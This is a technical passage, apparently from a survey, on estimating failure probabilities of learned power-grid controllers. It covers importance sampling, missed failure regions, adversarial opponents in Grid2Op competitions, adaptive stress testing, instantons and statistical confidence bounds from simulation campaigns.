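The cross-entropy campaigns finished two to five times faster, but they used fewer runs and had larger errors. The last column, calculated from the reported errors, allows a fairer comparison. Guo and colleagues prove that importance sampling beats direct sampling with the same number of runs only if the average weight of failures, with each failure counted as often as it really occurs, is below 1. This average is below 1 for the two middle thresholds and above 1 for the other two, including the rarest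 event, where direct sampling would need only about half as many runs for the same error.

One likely reason is that the program learns a single kind of proposal for large overloads in general, not one for each threshold. The weights were also fairly even, which suggests the learned proposal stayed close to the original distribution. Most of the reduction in computation in this study comes from the surrogate, not the sampling. The same applies to *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2025), which reports a thousandfold gain on a 32-node model of Israel's grid. That figure combines targeted sampling with two shortcuts for solving the equations.

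Agreement between the two sampling methods only shows that both estimate the surrogate's probabilities correctly. In one severe example, the angle across a line reached 3.8 radians in the detailed simulation and 4.2 in the surrogate. The linear formula for the flow is accurate only for small angles, and at 3.8 radians it gives the flow the wrong sign. Rare-event methods make surrogate error a bigger problem because they steer sampling towards extreme scenarios, where a surrogate is least reliable.

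A tester can rerun some of the surrogate's failures in the detailed simulator to estimate how many are real, but this doesn't account for failures the surrogate misses. Suppose the surrogate gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and the detailed simulator confirms 70 percent of those rerun, which lowers the estimate to 0.7 in 1,000. If 1 in 1,000 of the scenarios that the surrogate classifies as safe also fail, the true probability is about 1.7 in 1,000, and finding those missed failures takes thousands of detailed runs.

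All the probabilities in the table are conditional on a fault. If a secondary overload follows 1 in 1,000 faults and the grid has 50 faults a year, the overload happens once in 20 years on average. Almada and colleagues don't estimate the number of faults. They assume that all 329 lines are equally likely to fail. They also assume that the time until the phase closes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 seconds, so only 0.7 percent of faults last longer than half a second. If the protection on a real grid always waits half a second or more, the probabilities could be much higher.

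The study doesn't include a learned controller, but a controller's earlier switching would determine the flows when the fault occurs. A tester could estimate the overload probability before and after a switching action to see whether the action makes the grid more vulnerable.

### Failure regions that the sampler misses

Suppose a controller fails in two separate regions of the scenario space, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search has found only the first, so the proposal draws from it half of the time but from the second only once in a million draws. In a campaign of 10,000 runs, the chance of never drawing from the second region is

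(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 = 99 percent.

Campaigns in which no run hits the second region give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, half of the true value, with an error bar of about 1 percent. In most of the remaining campaigns, one run hits the second region. If its weight is 0.0001 / 0.000001 = 100, it adds 0.01 to the estimate, which ends up about 50 times the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare huge overestimates balance the common underestimates. Repeating the campaign a few times with the same proposal won't help much, since the results will probably agree on the same wrong value.

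Chan and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a network of five components. The network fails if component 3 fails, if components 1 and 2 both fail, or if components 4 and 5 both fail. Each route contributes about a third of the total failure probability of 2.8 in 1,000. Component 3 fails once in 1,000 cases, so a first batch of 1,000 scenarios has a 37 percent chance of containing no such failure. The standard method then sets the component's failure probability in the proposal to zero, so no later batch can include that failure. Across 500 campaigns, the estimates formed three clusters, depending on whether the proposal had missed none, one or two of the routes.

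Learned controllers may be especially prone to isolated failure regions. Suppose a controller on the three-line grid usually works well, but a quirk in its training makes it open a healthy line whenever another line has just failed and the flow is between 291 and 293 MW. Scenarios at 290 and 294 MW look harmless, so no gradual increase in severity leads towards the failure. Subset simulation would keep the most heavily loaded scenarios and move away from this range. If the quirk causes failures with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the first 1,000 scenarios have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a failure.

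### Remedies and their limits

Chan and colleagues modified the cross-entropy method by using a mixture of distributions, so that each can represent a different route to failure, and by adding a statistical prior that keeps every outage probability above zero. On the five-component network, their method found all three routes in most campaigns. Its estimates varied by about 10 percent after an average of 4,050 runs, compared with 30 percent for direct sampling with as many runs. The prior has to be moderately strong, because without one the method overfits the few failures sampled so far, while a very strong one largely overrides them.

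A defensive mixture prevents extreme weights by drawing a fixed share of scenarios from the real distribution. If the share is 10 percent, g is at least 0.1 × f everywhere and no weight can exceed 10. In the example with two regions, hitting the second region then raises the estimate to about 11 in 10,000 instead of 101 in 10,000. But only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs come from the real distribution, and they have a 10 percent chance of hitting the second region. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 runs from the real distribution. For a region the search has missed, the mixture is no more efficient than direct sampling.

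Starting the search from several places can reveal more regions. If each start has an independent 20 percent chance of finding the second region, ten starts have an 89 percent chance of finding it. If the chance per start is 0.1 percent, ten starts have only a 1 percent chance. It therefore helps to vary the kind of start, using, for example, known dangerous outages, points near the security boundary and reconstructed blackouts. The tester can then give each region found its own part of the proposal.

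Arief and colleagues more cautiously estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. They construct a set meant to contain every failure and estimate the probability of that set. Any region that tests haven't ruled out stays in the set, so the estimate should be too high rather than too low. Their "efficiency certificate" guarantees that the sampling is efficient for this upper bound.

The method needs an assumption about the shape of the failure set to rule out whole regions after a limited number of tests. Arief and colleagues assume that if a scenario fails, any scenario that is at least as extreme in every variable fails too. This is reasonable for the three-line grid without a controller, because if the grid survives the loss of a line at 300 MW, it should also survive at 292 MW. But the controller with the quirk survives at 300 MW and fails at 292 MW. After a successful test at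 300 MW, the method would wrongly exclude 292 MW from the possible failures, and its supposed upper bound on the failure probability could be too low.

A tester can check any of these methods by planting a failure. The tester modifies the controller so that it fails in a small, known range of scenarios, calculates the probability of that range directly, and has someone who doesn't know the range run the simulation campaign. If the method misses the planted failure, a small error bar on its estimate for the original controller deserves little trust. Even if the method finds it, the controller may still have other failures that are harder to find.

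## Random outages and adversarial opponents in tests of learned controllers

In most published tests of learned grid controllers, researchers take lines out at random, or write a program that picks the lines, and report how long the controller keeps the grid running. They don't estimate a failure probability. Such tests can reveal serious weaknesses, but some are so easy that almost any controller would pass.

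### Outages, noisier loads and tighter limits

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, forced a line outage on a 14-substation grid and compared three designs. The first is a learned policy alone. The second adds a safety shield, which simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if a line would exceed its limit. In the third, the learned policy sets broad switching goals and a lower layer with a shield carries them out. Each design faced 20 episodes of at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours:

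| Design | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| With shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchy and shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The third design reached the limit all 20 times, so the test doesn't show how much longer it would have lasted, and 20 successes are too few to reveal much about rare failures. The first design was weak even without forced outages, surviving only 164 steps on average.

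The shield may also do harm. According to the appendix, it blocks any action that would leave a line above 98 percent of its limit, and does nothing instead. If an outage pushed a line to 130 percent, the shield would therefore block an action that brought it down to 105 percent. The paper's numbers need replication, because it is inconsistent about whether the outage comes at the start of an episode or later, and it still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures.

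In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) tested a controller that adjusts generators to keep the frequency steady on a 140-node grid. Shamseldein planned to trip the 20 lines with the largest flows and the 20 largest generators, but the AC power flow failed to converge for 19 of the 20 line trips, so those cases went untested. Shamseldein blames the grid model, whose narrow voltage margins and tightly coupled areas make it hard to solve with Newton's method after a line trip. But Shamseldein also describes these cases as heading towards voltage collapse, which would be a real grid failure. Continuation power flow, one of Shamseldein's proposed remedies, could help settle which explanation is right.

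The simulations of all 20 generator trips converged and the frequency stayed at 60 Hz, but the simulator balances generation and load at every step, which keeps the frequency near 60 Hz under any controller. In a separate test with the grid's original inertia, the safety checks rejected 99.9 percent of the learned controller's proposals, and a conventional controller acted instead. Testers should report how often a fallback takes over, because otherwise the learned controller gets credit for the fallback's work.

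Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, made demand less predictable instead of forcing outages. They trained five policies on a DC model with 59 lines, froze the policies, and then multiplied the random deviations in load by 1.4, so that a 10 percent rise became 14 percent. Every policy faced the same ten load series. With only a load forecast as input, 45 of the 50 runs lasted the full 3,000 steps (about ten days). That number rose to 48 with forecasts corrected using noisy measurements and to 49 with the true loads.

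Hu and colleagues follow two practices worth copying. They average over the five policies and compare ten pairs of results, because the policies share ten load series and the 50 tests are therefore not independent. They also fixed the factor of 1.4 beforehand on separate data, so they could not pick the stress level that made their method look best.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, provide a set of benchmarks with fixed stress tests, each of which changes one condition by a known amount. In the transmission task, a controller schedules 54 generators on a 118-node grid for a day. One stress test cuts all line limits to 85 percent, and another raises demand by 15 percent. The table gives the rates of line overload for two training methods:

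| Training method | Ordinary test | Limits at 85% | Demand up 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise cost | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Minimise cost, with penalties that adapt to violations | 6% | 16% | 9% |

The penalties make the controller much safer but raise the operating cost from £1.58 million to £3.50 million a day. Even 6 percent is far too high for a real grid. Lower limits resemble a hot day, when every line can carry less, but neither stress test removes a line.

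### Grid2Op's opponent and its budget

An opponent is a program that monitors the grid and chooses disturbances to make the controller fail. Unlike a fixed stress test, it reacts to the controller. In the usual setups of the Grid2Op simulator, it can only disconnect lines.

According to Grid2Op's documentation, the opponent needs a budget because an unlimited opponent could cut every line that supplies a customer, and no controller could prevent the failure. On the three-line grid, an opponent that can cut all three lines always blacks out a city without its own power plant. An opponent with a budget of two lines tests whether the controller sheds load in time, and one with a budget of one line tests redispatch when the flow is above 320 MW.

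In the setup for a 2020 competition, the opponent could attack only ten of the grid's 59 lines. Its daily budget allowed one attack, which disconnected a line for four hours (48 five-minute steps). The controller couldn't reconnect the line during that time.

Grid2Op's developers would ideally use an "oracle opponent" that always disconnects the worst line for a given controller. A controller that survived this one attack would also survive the loss of any other line the opponent is allowed to attack. Such an opponent is very hard to build, so they use simpler ones.

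A random opponent picks among the permitted lines without regard to their loading. A weighted opponent prefers lines that are carrying a lot of power. In the competition, the chance of attacking line i was proportional to

ρᵢ / αᵢ

where ρᵢ is the line's current loading and αᵢ its average loading. Suppose line A usually runs at 60 percent and is now at 66, while line B usually runs at 20 percent and is now at 30. Their weights are 1.1 and 1.5, so the opponent is more likely to attack B although A carries more. Dividing by the average spreads the attacks over all ten lines.

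A learned opponent is itself a trained policy, which discovers by trial and error which outages hurt the controller most.

Weighted and learned opponents respond to the state of the grid, so two controllers can face different attacks even from the same starting point. Grid2Op can replay the attacks from a recorded run so that both controllers face the same ones.

### Competition winners under attack

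In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) introduced the weighted opponent and ran several competition entries with and without it. On their scale, doing nothing scores 0 and completing a scenario scores at least 80. The best entry from the competition with an opponent scored 71 without attacks and 61 with them. A strong entry from an earlier competition, which had no opponent, fell from 58 to 19.

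This suggests practice against an opponent helps, but Omnes and colleagues had only one strong entry from the earlier competition. The entries also differed in design, and the later ones faced the opponent their developers had prepared for.

A second test measured how well each controller prepared the grid for an outage. At every step, the program simulated the loss of each of the ten lines before the controller could respond. The best entry left the grid better prepared for all ten losses than a baseline that only reconnects lines. Another entry, which had scored 52 under attack, left the grid barely better prepared than that baseline did. It probably relied on responding after each outage, which works only if it can respond in time.

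Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained the opponent as well. They set up its task as a decision process:

- The state is the condition of the grid, including its topology, generation, loads and flows.
- An action disconnects one permitted line. The opponent can attack once every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and may choose from roughly a sixth of the lines.
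- The next state depends on the grid and on the controller's response, with the controller's policy held fixed.
- The reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed.

They attacked the winners of two 2020 competitions, KAIST and PARL, in scenarios of up to 864 steps (three days). The two ran on different grids, so only numbers in the same column are comparable:

| Opponent | Steps survived by KAIST | Steps survived by PARL |
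|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 55 | 104 |
| Weighted | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 35 | 7 |

Random outages alone ruined KAIST's performance. PARL had won the competition that used the weighted opponent, but the learned opponent defeated it within about 35 minutes. Attacks were nearly six times as frequent as in that competition, which probably explains part of the drop in performance under every opponent.

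Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. That makes sense for comparing controllers, since none could have prevented the blackout, but it also removes some of the grid's most dangerous outages from the test.

Good performance without attacks did not guarantee robustness. In another comparison, KAIST survived 790 steps without an opponent, while a rival controller, NANYANG, survived only 451. Against an opponent trained on KAIST, KAIST survived 18 steps and NANYANG 98. The attacks therefore also worked on a controller that the opponent had not been trained on, so keeping a controller's code secret is not a sufficient defence.

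### What adversarial training gained

In adversarial training, the controller practises against an opponent. Pan and colleagues first trained KAIST normally for 100 rounds, then for another 100 against one fixed opponent. They tested each version against all the opponents and measured the steps it survived:

| Opponent in training | No attacks | Random | Weighted | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
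| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned opponent helped in every test, even when the test included no attacks. Training against random attacks roughly tripled survival under weighted attacks, but seems to have weakened the controller against the learned opponent, where it survived 24 steps instead of 46. The standard errors are 8 and 10 steps, so the decline may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

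The 333 steps in the last row are encouraging but don't establish how robust the controller is, because the learned opponent stayed fixed while the controller adapted to it. A new opponent trained against the improved controller might expose other weaknesses. Pan and colleagues left repeated training of both sides for later work.

### Newer opponents and older problems

Recent opponents are more varied. In the 2026 challenge that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, each region of a 118-node grid has its own opponent. Attacks start about every 32 hours and last two hours on average, and outages in several regions can overlap. The opponent ranks its n permitted lines from least loaded (k = 0) to most loaded (k = n − 1) and gives each a weight of

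4^(k / (n − 1))

With five lines, the most heavily loaded one has a 36 percent chance of being the target and the least loaded one 9 percent.

The entry completed 189 of 208 scenarios, partly because it exploited the rule that cancels attacks. Even without this loophole, the result would not be a failure rate for a real grid, because each region is attacked every 32 hours, or about 270 times a year, and always on a short list of lines.

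*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) screened every set of one to five initial line outages on a 14-node grid with 25 percent more load, and added an opponent that attacks at every step. Peter and Korkali believe this was the first N-k screening of a learned grid controller. As initial outages increased from one to five, the average survival score fell from 70 to 1 without the controller and rose from 95 to 99 with it.

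It is hard to believe that losing more lines helps. The opponent's formula is also suspect, because it would have the opponent disconnect every permitted line, which here means the whole grid, if no line is heavily loaded. No controller could survive that, so the program must have worked differently from the formula.

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports that controllers trained with an opponent earned less reward, with less variation between runs. It interprets the lower variation as a sign of robustness, but controllers that all fail early also give similar results.

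*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a 14-substation grid, found that controllers still struggle against opponents. It also notes that different studies attack different lines, so their scores are hard to compare.

Opponents can also attack measurements. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) tests a voltage controller on a 123-node local network by slightly changing its readings in the direction that should mislead it most. The 50 test episodes are random variations, of up to 20 percent, on three basic load profiles, so they are less varied than 50 separate profiles would be.

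### The worst disturbance or the most probable failure

A budget-limited opponent searches for the worst disturbance:

maximise severity(x) over scenarios x with cost(x) ≤ budget

This resembles the worst-case optimisation described earlier, with the actual controller in place of a perfect operator. The resulting event depends on the budget and may be one that almost never happens.

The alternative is to look for the most probable failure:

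maximise f(x) over scenarios x that end in failure

where f is the scenario distribution. Suppose a controller on the three-line grid has two weaknesses. Losing two lines blacks out the whole city, 300 MW, with a probability of 1 in a million per day. Losing one line during a sudden drop in wind makes the controller open the wrong line and costs 100 MW, with a probability of 2 in 100,000. With a budget of two lines, the first search returns the double outage. The second returns the drop in wind, which is 20 times as likely and more urgent to fix.

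### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure in a scenario that unfolds over many steps. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) defines the goal as maximising the probability of a whole sequence of events, provided that it ends in a failure. A search program, often a reinforcement learner, chooses the disturbances at each step. The program can treat the simulator as a black box that returns only the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred (*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, 2020).

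The search program's reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives ln P(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives 0.
- If the run ends without failure, it receives −α − β × m.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most probable has the highest total. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes α as a fixed penalty for missing a failure and the β term as an optional hint. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), m is a miss distance, so the search program is penalized less when a run comes closer to a failure. On a grid, m could be the spare capacity of the most heavily loaded line.

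The penalty has to be large. In the example with the drop in wind, the failing sequence scores ln(0.00002) = −10.8. An uneventful day has a log probability near 0, so with α = 5 and no hint it scores about −5. The search program would then rank the uneventful day higher and never report the failure.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, and found several kinds of near mid-air collision. The results contributed to the system's certification. A variant compares the new system with an older one. A grid tester could use it to search for the most probable scenario in which the learned controller causes a blackout that doing nothing would have avoided. It is unclear whether anyone has applied either version to a learned grid controller.

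### Instantons

*Predicting Failures in Power Grids* (2010) searches for the most probable failure caused by demand alone. It uses DC power flow and solves

maximise P(d) over demand patterns d that force even the best dispatch to shed load

These patterns lie beyond a surface in the space of possible demands. An instanton is a point on this surface that is more probable than all neighbouring points on the surface. A grid can have many instantons, each representing a different way to fail. In the examples studied, the most probable ones involved unusual demand at only a few nodes.

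Suppose one line of the three-line grid is out and the other two can carry 320 MW. Two districts have an average demand of 150 MW each, with independent normal variations of 3 and 6 MW (standard deviations). Load shedding starts when their demand rises by a total of 20 MW. The most probable way to reach that point minimises

(a/3)² + (b/6)² with a + b = 20

where a and b are the increases in the two districts. The solution is a = 4 and b = 16, so most of the rise comes from the district with the more variable demand. This point is 2.98 standard deviations from normal, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.14 percent. Distance gives the probability so directly only because the boundary here is a single straight line. On a real grid, instantons are more useful as starting points for importance sampling.

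Testing a learned controller means searching for cases where the controller fails, instead of cases where even the best dispatch has to shed load. The controller may fail at demand levels much closer to normal, so its most probable failure can be far more likely than the grid's most probable failure. The controller's failures may also form isolated pockets that a search along the original load-shedding boundary would miss.

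### What a search can prove

A failure found by any of these methods disproves the claim that the controller handles every disturbance only if the simulator is accurate. The tester should therefore rerun the scenario in a more detailed model and check that the disturbance could happen. It also helps to run the same scenario with a slower search for good actions, including doing nothing. If the search finds an action that would have saved the grid, the failure was due to the controller's choices; otherwise, the scenario may have been impossible to survive.

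An incomplete search that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure probability, and a weak search can make a controller look far more robust than it is. In Pan and colleagues' tests, KAIST ran for 444 steps on average when the opponent had been trained against a poor controller, but only 18 when the opponent had been trained against KAIST itself.

A tester can sometimes try every possible attack. With ten permitted lines, 288 possible starting times and one attack of fixed length, a day has 2,880 possible attacks. If the controller and simulator are deterministic, the tester can run them all and determine whether the controller survives every one under that day's load and weather. But a week with one attack a day has up to 2,880^7, or about 10^24, possible sequences. The tester can't check each day separately, because the controller's response to Monday's attack can change the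 state of the grid on Tuesday.

After adversarial training, a controller's survival against the same opponent shows that it learned to handle that opponent's attacks, but not that it can handle others. For a fairer test, developers can keep some opponents and some attackable lines out of training, then train a new opponent against the finished controller. If the new opponent succeeds and they retrain the controller on those attacks, they need another new opponent for the next test.

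## How much confidence a finite simulation campaign gives

A controller that passes every test may still fail in operation, and the number of tests limits how low a failure probability the campaign can demonstrate. The basic calculation of this limit assumes that the runs are independent, that they come from the right scenario distribution and that the simulator is accurate.

### Runs without a failure

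Suppose a controller fails in a random scenario with probability p. It survives n independent scenarios with probability (1 − p)^n. If that is below 5 percent for some value of p, a clean campaign would be surprising and the tester rules the value out. The largest value that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
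|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If n independent episodes produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Malik's best design completed all 20 of its episodes, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about one in seven.

The 95 percent refers to the method, so if testers use the formula on many controllers, the bound will be too low for at most 5 percent of them. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which is about permissions for AI agents, warns against reading the bound as the probability that the next action fails. It also notes that a bound per action gives little information about a long series of actions. If each scenario lasts a day, 3,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a 0.1 percent chance of failure per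 day, and therefore with a 31 percent chance of at least one failure in a year.

The formula requires runs drawn directly from the scenario distribution, so it doesn't apply to adversarial search or importance sampling, which can miss a failure region altogether.

### A few failures

If k of n runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval contains every failure probability for which that result would not be surprising. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the interval's upper limit to decide whether to accept a learned policy that can be queried but not inspected. This upper limit is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where 1 − δ is the confidence level.

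| Failures in 3,000 runs | Observed rate | Two-sided 95% interval | Runs needed for an upper bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.12% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.001% to 0.19% | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% to 0.29% | 7,800 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.05% to 0.39% | 10,500 |

(The last column uses the one-sided bound from the previous table.)

The tester has to fix the number of runs beforehand. If the tester adds runs after each failure until the bound is good enough, the controller gets several chances to pass, and the error rate rises above 5 percent.

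The usual normal approximation doesn't work here. For one failure in 3,000 runs, it gives an interval from −0.03 to 0.10 percent, and for no failures, it gives an interval of zero width. GS and colleagues reject it because its intervals contain the true value much less often than they should when failures are rare.

A rough estimate takes far fewer runs than a precise one. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013) report in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed* that 11 occurrences are enough to estimate a rare event's probability within a factor of 2 with 95 percent confidence. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, that means about 110,000 runs, compared with the million needed for a 10 percent error.

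### What a prior adds

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how likely each value of p seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a uniform prior, common in safety work, that treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the expected failure probability after n runs without a failure is 1/(n + 2), or 8.3 percent after ten runs.

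Other priors give very different answers from the same 3,000 clean runs:

| Belief before the test | Expected failure probability after it |
|---|---|
| All values from 0 to 1 equally likely | 33 in 100,000 |
| 50% chance that p is 1 in 1,000, otherwise 1 in 100,000 | 5.8 in 100,000 |
| 10% chance that p is 1 in 1,000, otherwise 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 in 100,000 |

A confident prior therefore needs its own evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Learned grid controllers have hardly any such record.

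Conservative Bayesian inference requires the tester to state only one or two prior beliefs, then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a tester is 75 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts 75 percent probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the rest on a rate just above 1 in 10,000. Reaching 95 percent confidence then takes about 20,500 demands without a failure, compared with 30,000 without the prior belief.

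### Runs that share a load series or a weather year

Hu and colleagues ran five policies on the same ten load series. Suppose all 50 runs had finished without a failure. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure probability would be 5.8 percent. But if the load series alone determined whether a run failed, the 50 runs would amount to only ten independent tests, and the bound would be 26 percent.

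For cases in between, statisticians use an effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs that share a series and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the 50 runs count as 28 and the bound is about 10 percent. (This is an approximation, because the formula was derived for the variance of an average.) A clean campaign can't reveal ρ, since every outcome is the same. The safe choice is to count load series instead of runs.

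Even a weak correlation between runs can greatly reduce the effective sample size when many runs share the same data. If a tester takes 1,000 scenarios from ten weather years and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is 92 and the bound rises from 0.3 to 3.2 percent. Even with unlimited scenarios from those ten years, the effective sample size would never exceed 100. Dobson and Newman, in *Cascading blackout overall structure and some implications for sampling and mitigation*, call for proper sampling from the various sources of uncertainty. Drawing new outages for every run while repeating the same weather leaves the weather almost unsampled.

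Doubt about independence has a stranger consequence, which Salako and Zhao work out in detail. Suppose a tester considers three explanations:

- With probability 75 percent, runs are independent and the controller fails in 1 in 100,000.
- With probability 20 percent, runs are independent and it fails in 1 in 10,000.
- With probability 5 percent, it fails in 1 in 10,000 real scenarios, but the test runs all share one outcome.

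The tester's confidence in the first explanation rises to about 90 percent after 35,000 to 40,000 clean runs, then falls to 43 percent after 300,000. By then, we would expect about three failures if the first explanation were true, whereas having none is unsurprising under the third. Salako and Zhao note that a mediocre system might pass every test because the test cases are too easy or because the program that checks the results overlooks failures. A few isolated failures can therefore inspire more confidence than a perfect record, because they show that the test can detect failures.

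### Retuning and retraining

Suppose 100 versions of a controller each fail in 5 percent of scenarios, and a developer runs all of them on the same 100 test scenarios. Each version has only a 0.6 percent chance of passing all of them. If the versions fail in different scenarios, the chance that at least one passes them all is 45 percent. The developer could then pick that version and quote an upper bound of 3 percent on its failure rate, when the true rate is 5 percent.

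For a fixed list of versions, the tester can correct this by dividing the permitted 5 percent error among them, which requires about 2.5 times as many runs for the same bound. There is no such simple correction if the developer studies the failed scenarios and adjusts the controller until it passes them, because those scenarios have then become training data. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that one may have to assume that developers have already tuned a system to pass a zero-failure test.

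The remedy is to use fresh scenarios. A simulator can generate new outages without limit, but recorded weather years and reconstructed blackouts are limited, so the tester should keep some of them secret until the final test.

Retraining also invalidates the bound, even if the developer never looked at the test scenarios, because the new controller may lead the grid into different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses the same problem for safety thresholds. A threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, so the method adds a correction based on how far the policy change can shift the results.

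Testing each new version separately also lets the chance of error accumulate. If 20 versions each get an independent test with a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error can reach 64 percent. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) fix a total error budget for the controller's whole lifetime and release shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. If each version used only its own share of a 5 percent budget, the first would need about 3,700 clean runs for a bound of 0.1 percent, and the twentieth about 9,000. They reduce the number of runs needed by passing the budget of a successful test on to later ones. They also use a bound that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop.

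This method works even if the simulator is inaccurate. It records how the current, safe controller performs in the real system, then reweights those records by how much more or less likely the new controller would have been to take the same actions. A poor simulator only increases the amount of real data needed.

This would be hard to apply to rare failures on a grid. The weight of a record is the product of the ratios for all its decisions. If the ratio is 1.05 for each of the 288 five-minute decisions in a day, the weight exceeds a million, and the guarantee assumes a known limit on the weights. If operators have never opened a certain line, the records contain no information about what would happen if a controller did. Even if all the weights were 1, showing that a controller fails on at most 1 day in 10,000 would take about 30,000 days (82 years) of real operation without a failure.

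A simpler form of the same problem arises when a controller only advises. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that runs approved by a human measure the failure rate with review, while the operator needs to know the rate without review. Thousands of good switching proposals in a control room don't show what would have happened if nobody had rejected the bad ones.

### Errors that more runs don't reduce

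The total variation distance between two scenario distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of scenarios. The scenarios in which the controller fails are one such set, so the real and simulated failure probabilities differ by at most this distance.

Suppose the simulated failure probability is 1 in 10,000 and the distance is 1 in 1,000. The real probability could be anything from 0 to 11 in 10,000. With a million runs, sampling error adds about 0.2 in 10,000 to the upper end. Running a hundred times as many reduces that to 0.02, which lowers the upper end from 11.2 to 11.02 in 10,000.

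The difference in failure probability can be as large as the distance between the two distributions. If a tester left the ice storms out of the three-line example, the test distribution would be at a distance of 1 in 1,000 from the real one, and all of the missing probability would belong to scenarios that cause failure.

Simulator error is a third term:

real failure probability ≤ sampling bound + d + s

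where d is the total variation distance and s is the probability of a real scenario in which the controller fails although the simulator shows it surviving. With 3,000 clean runs, d = 0.1 percent and s = 0.2 percent, the total is 0.4 percent. With 300,000 clean runs it is still 0.301 percent.

Estimating s is itself a zero-failure test. If a tester reruns 300 scenarios in a much better simulator and finds no missed failure, the bound on s is 1 percent, ten times the sampling bound from the 3,000 runs. If the better simulator has errors too, s is larger still.

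*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between the simulator's next state and the real one for every state and action. The bound holds with a stated probability and depends on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the behaviour can change between the states the tester has checked. Such a constant is hard to find for a grid with protection, because a tiny error in the flow can determine whether a line trips.

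### Distributionally robust bounds

A tester can allow for error in the scenario distribution by calculating the highest failure probability over all distributions within some distance d of it. If d is measured as total variation distance, this bound is the simulated failure probability plus d. The bound hardly distinguishes between controllers whose failure probabilities are much smaller than d. For example, if d is 10 in 10,000, a controller that fails in 1 in 10,000 scenarios gets a bound of 11 in 10,000, and one that fails a tenth as often gets 10.1 in 10,000.

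The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far scenarios have to change, because it is the smallest average change that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose scenarios differ only in demand, every simulated scenario is at least 20 MW away from any failure, and the Wasserstein distance to the real distribution is 0.1 MW. Turning a share q of the simulated scenarios into failures requires an average change of at least 20 × q MW, so at most 0.1/20, or 0.5 percent, of real scenarios can be failures, and this bound is lower for a controller with more margin.

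*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses this distance to certify learned controllers for conditions that differ from training. The method is computationally practical for linear systems whose equations stay the same over time, which excludes a grid whose controller opens and closes lines. An isolated quirk, like the one between 291 and 293 MW in the earlier example, also leaves some ordinary scenarios with almost no margin.

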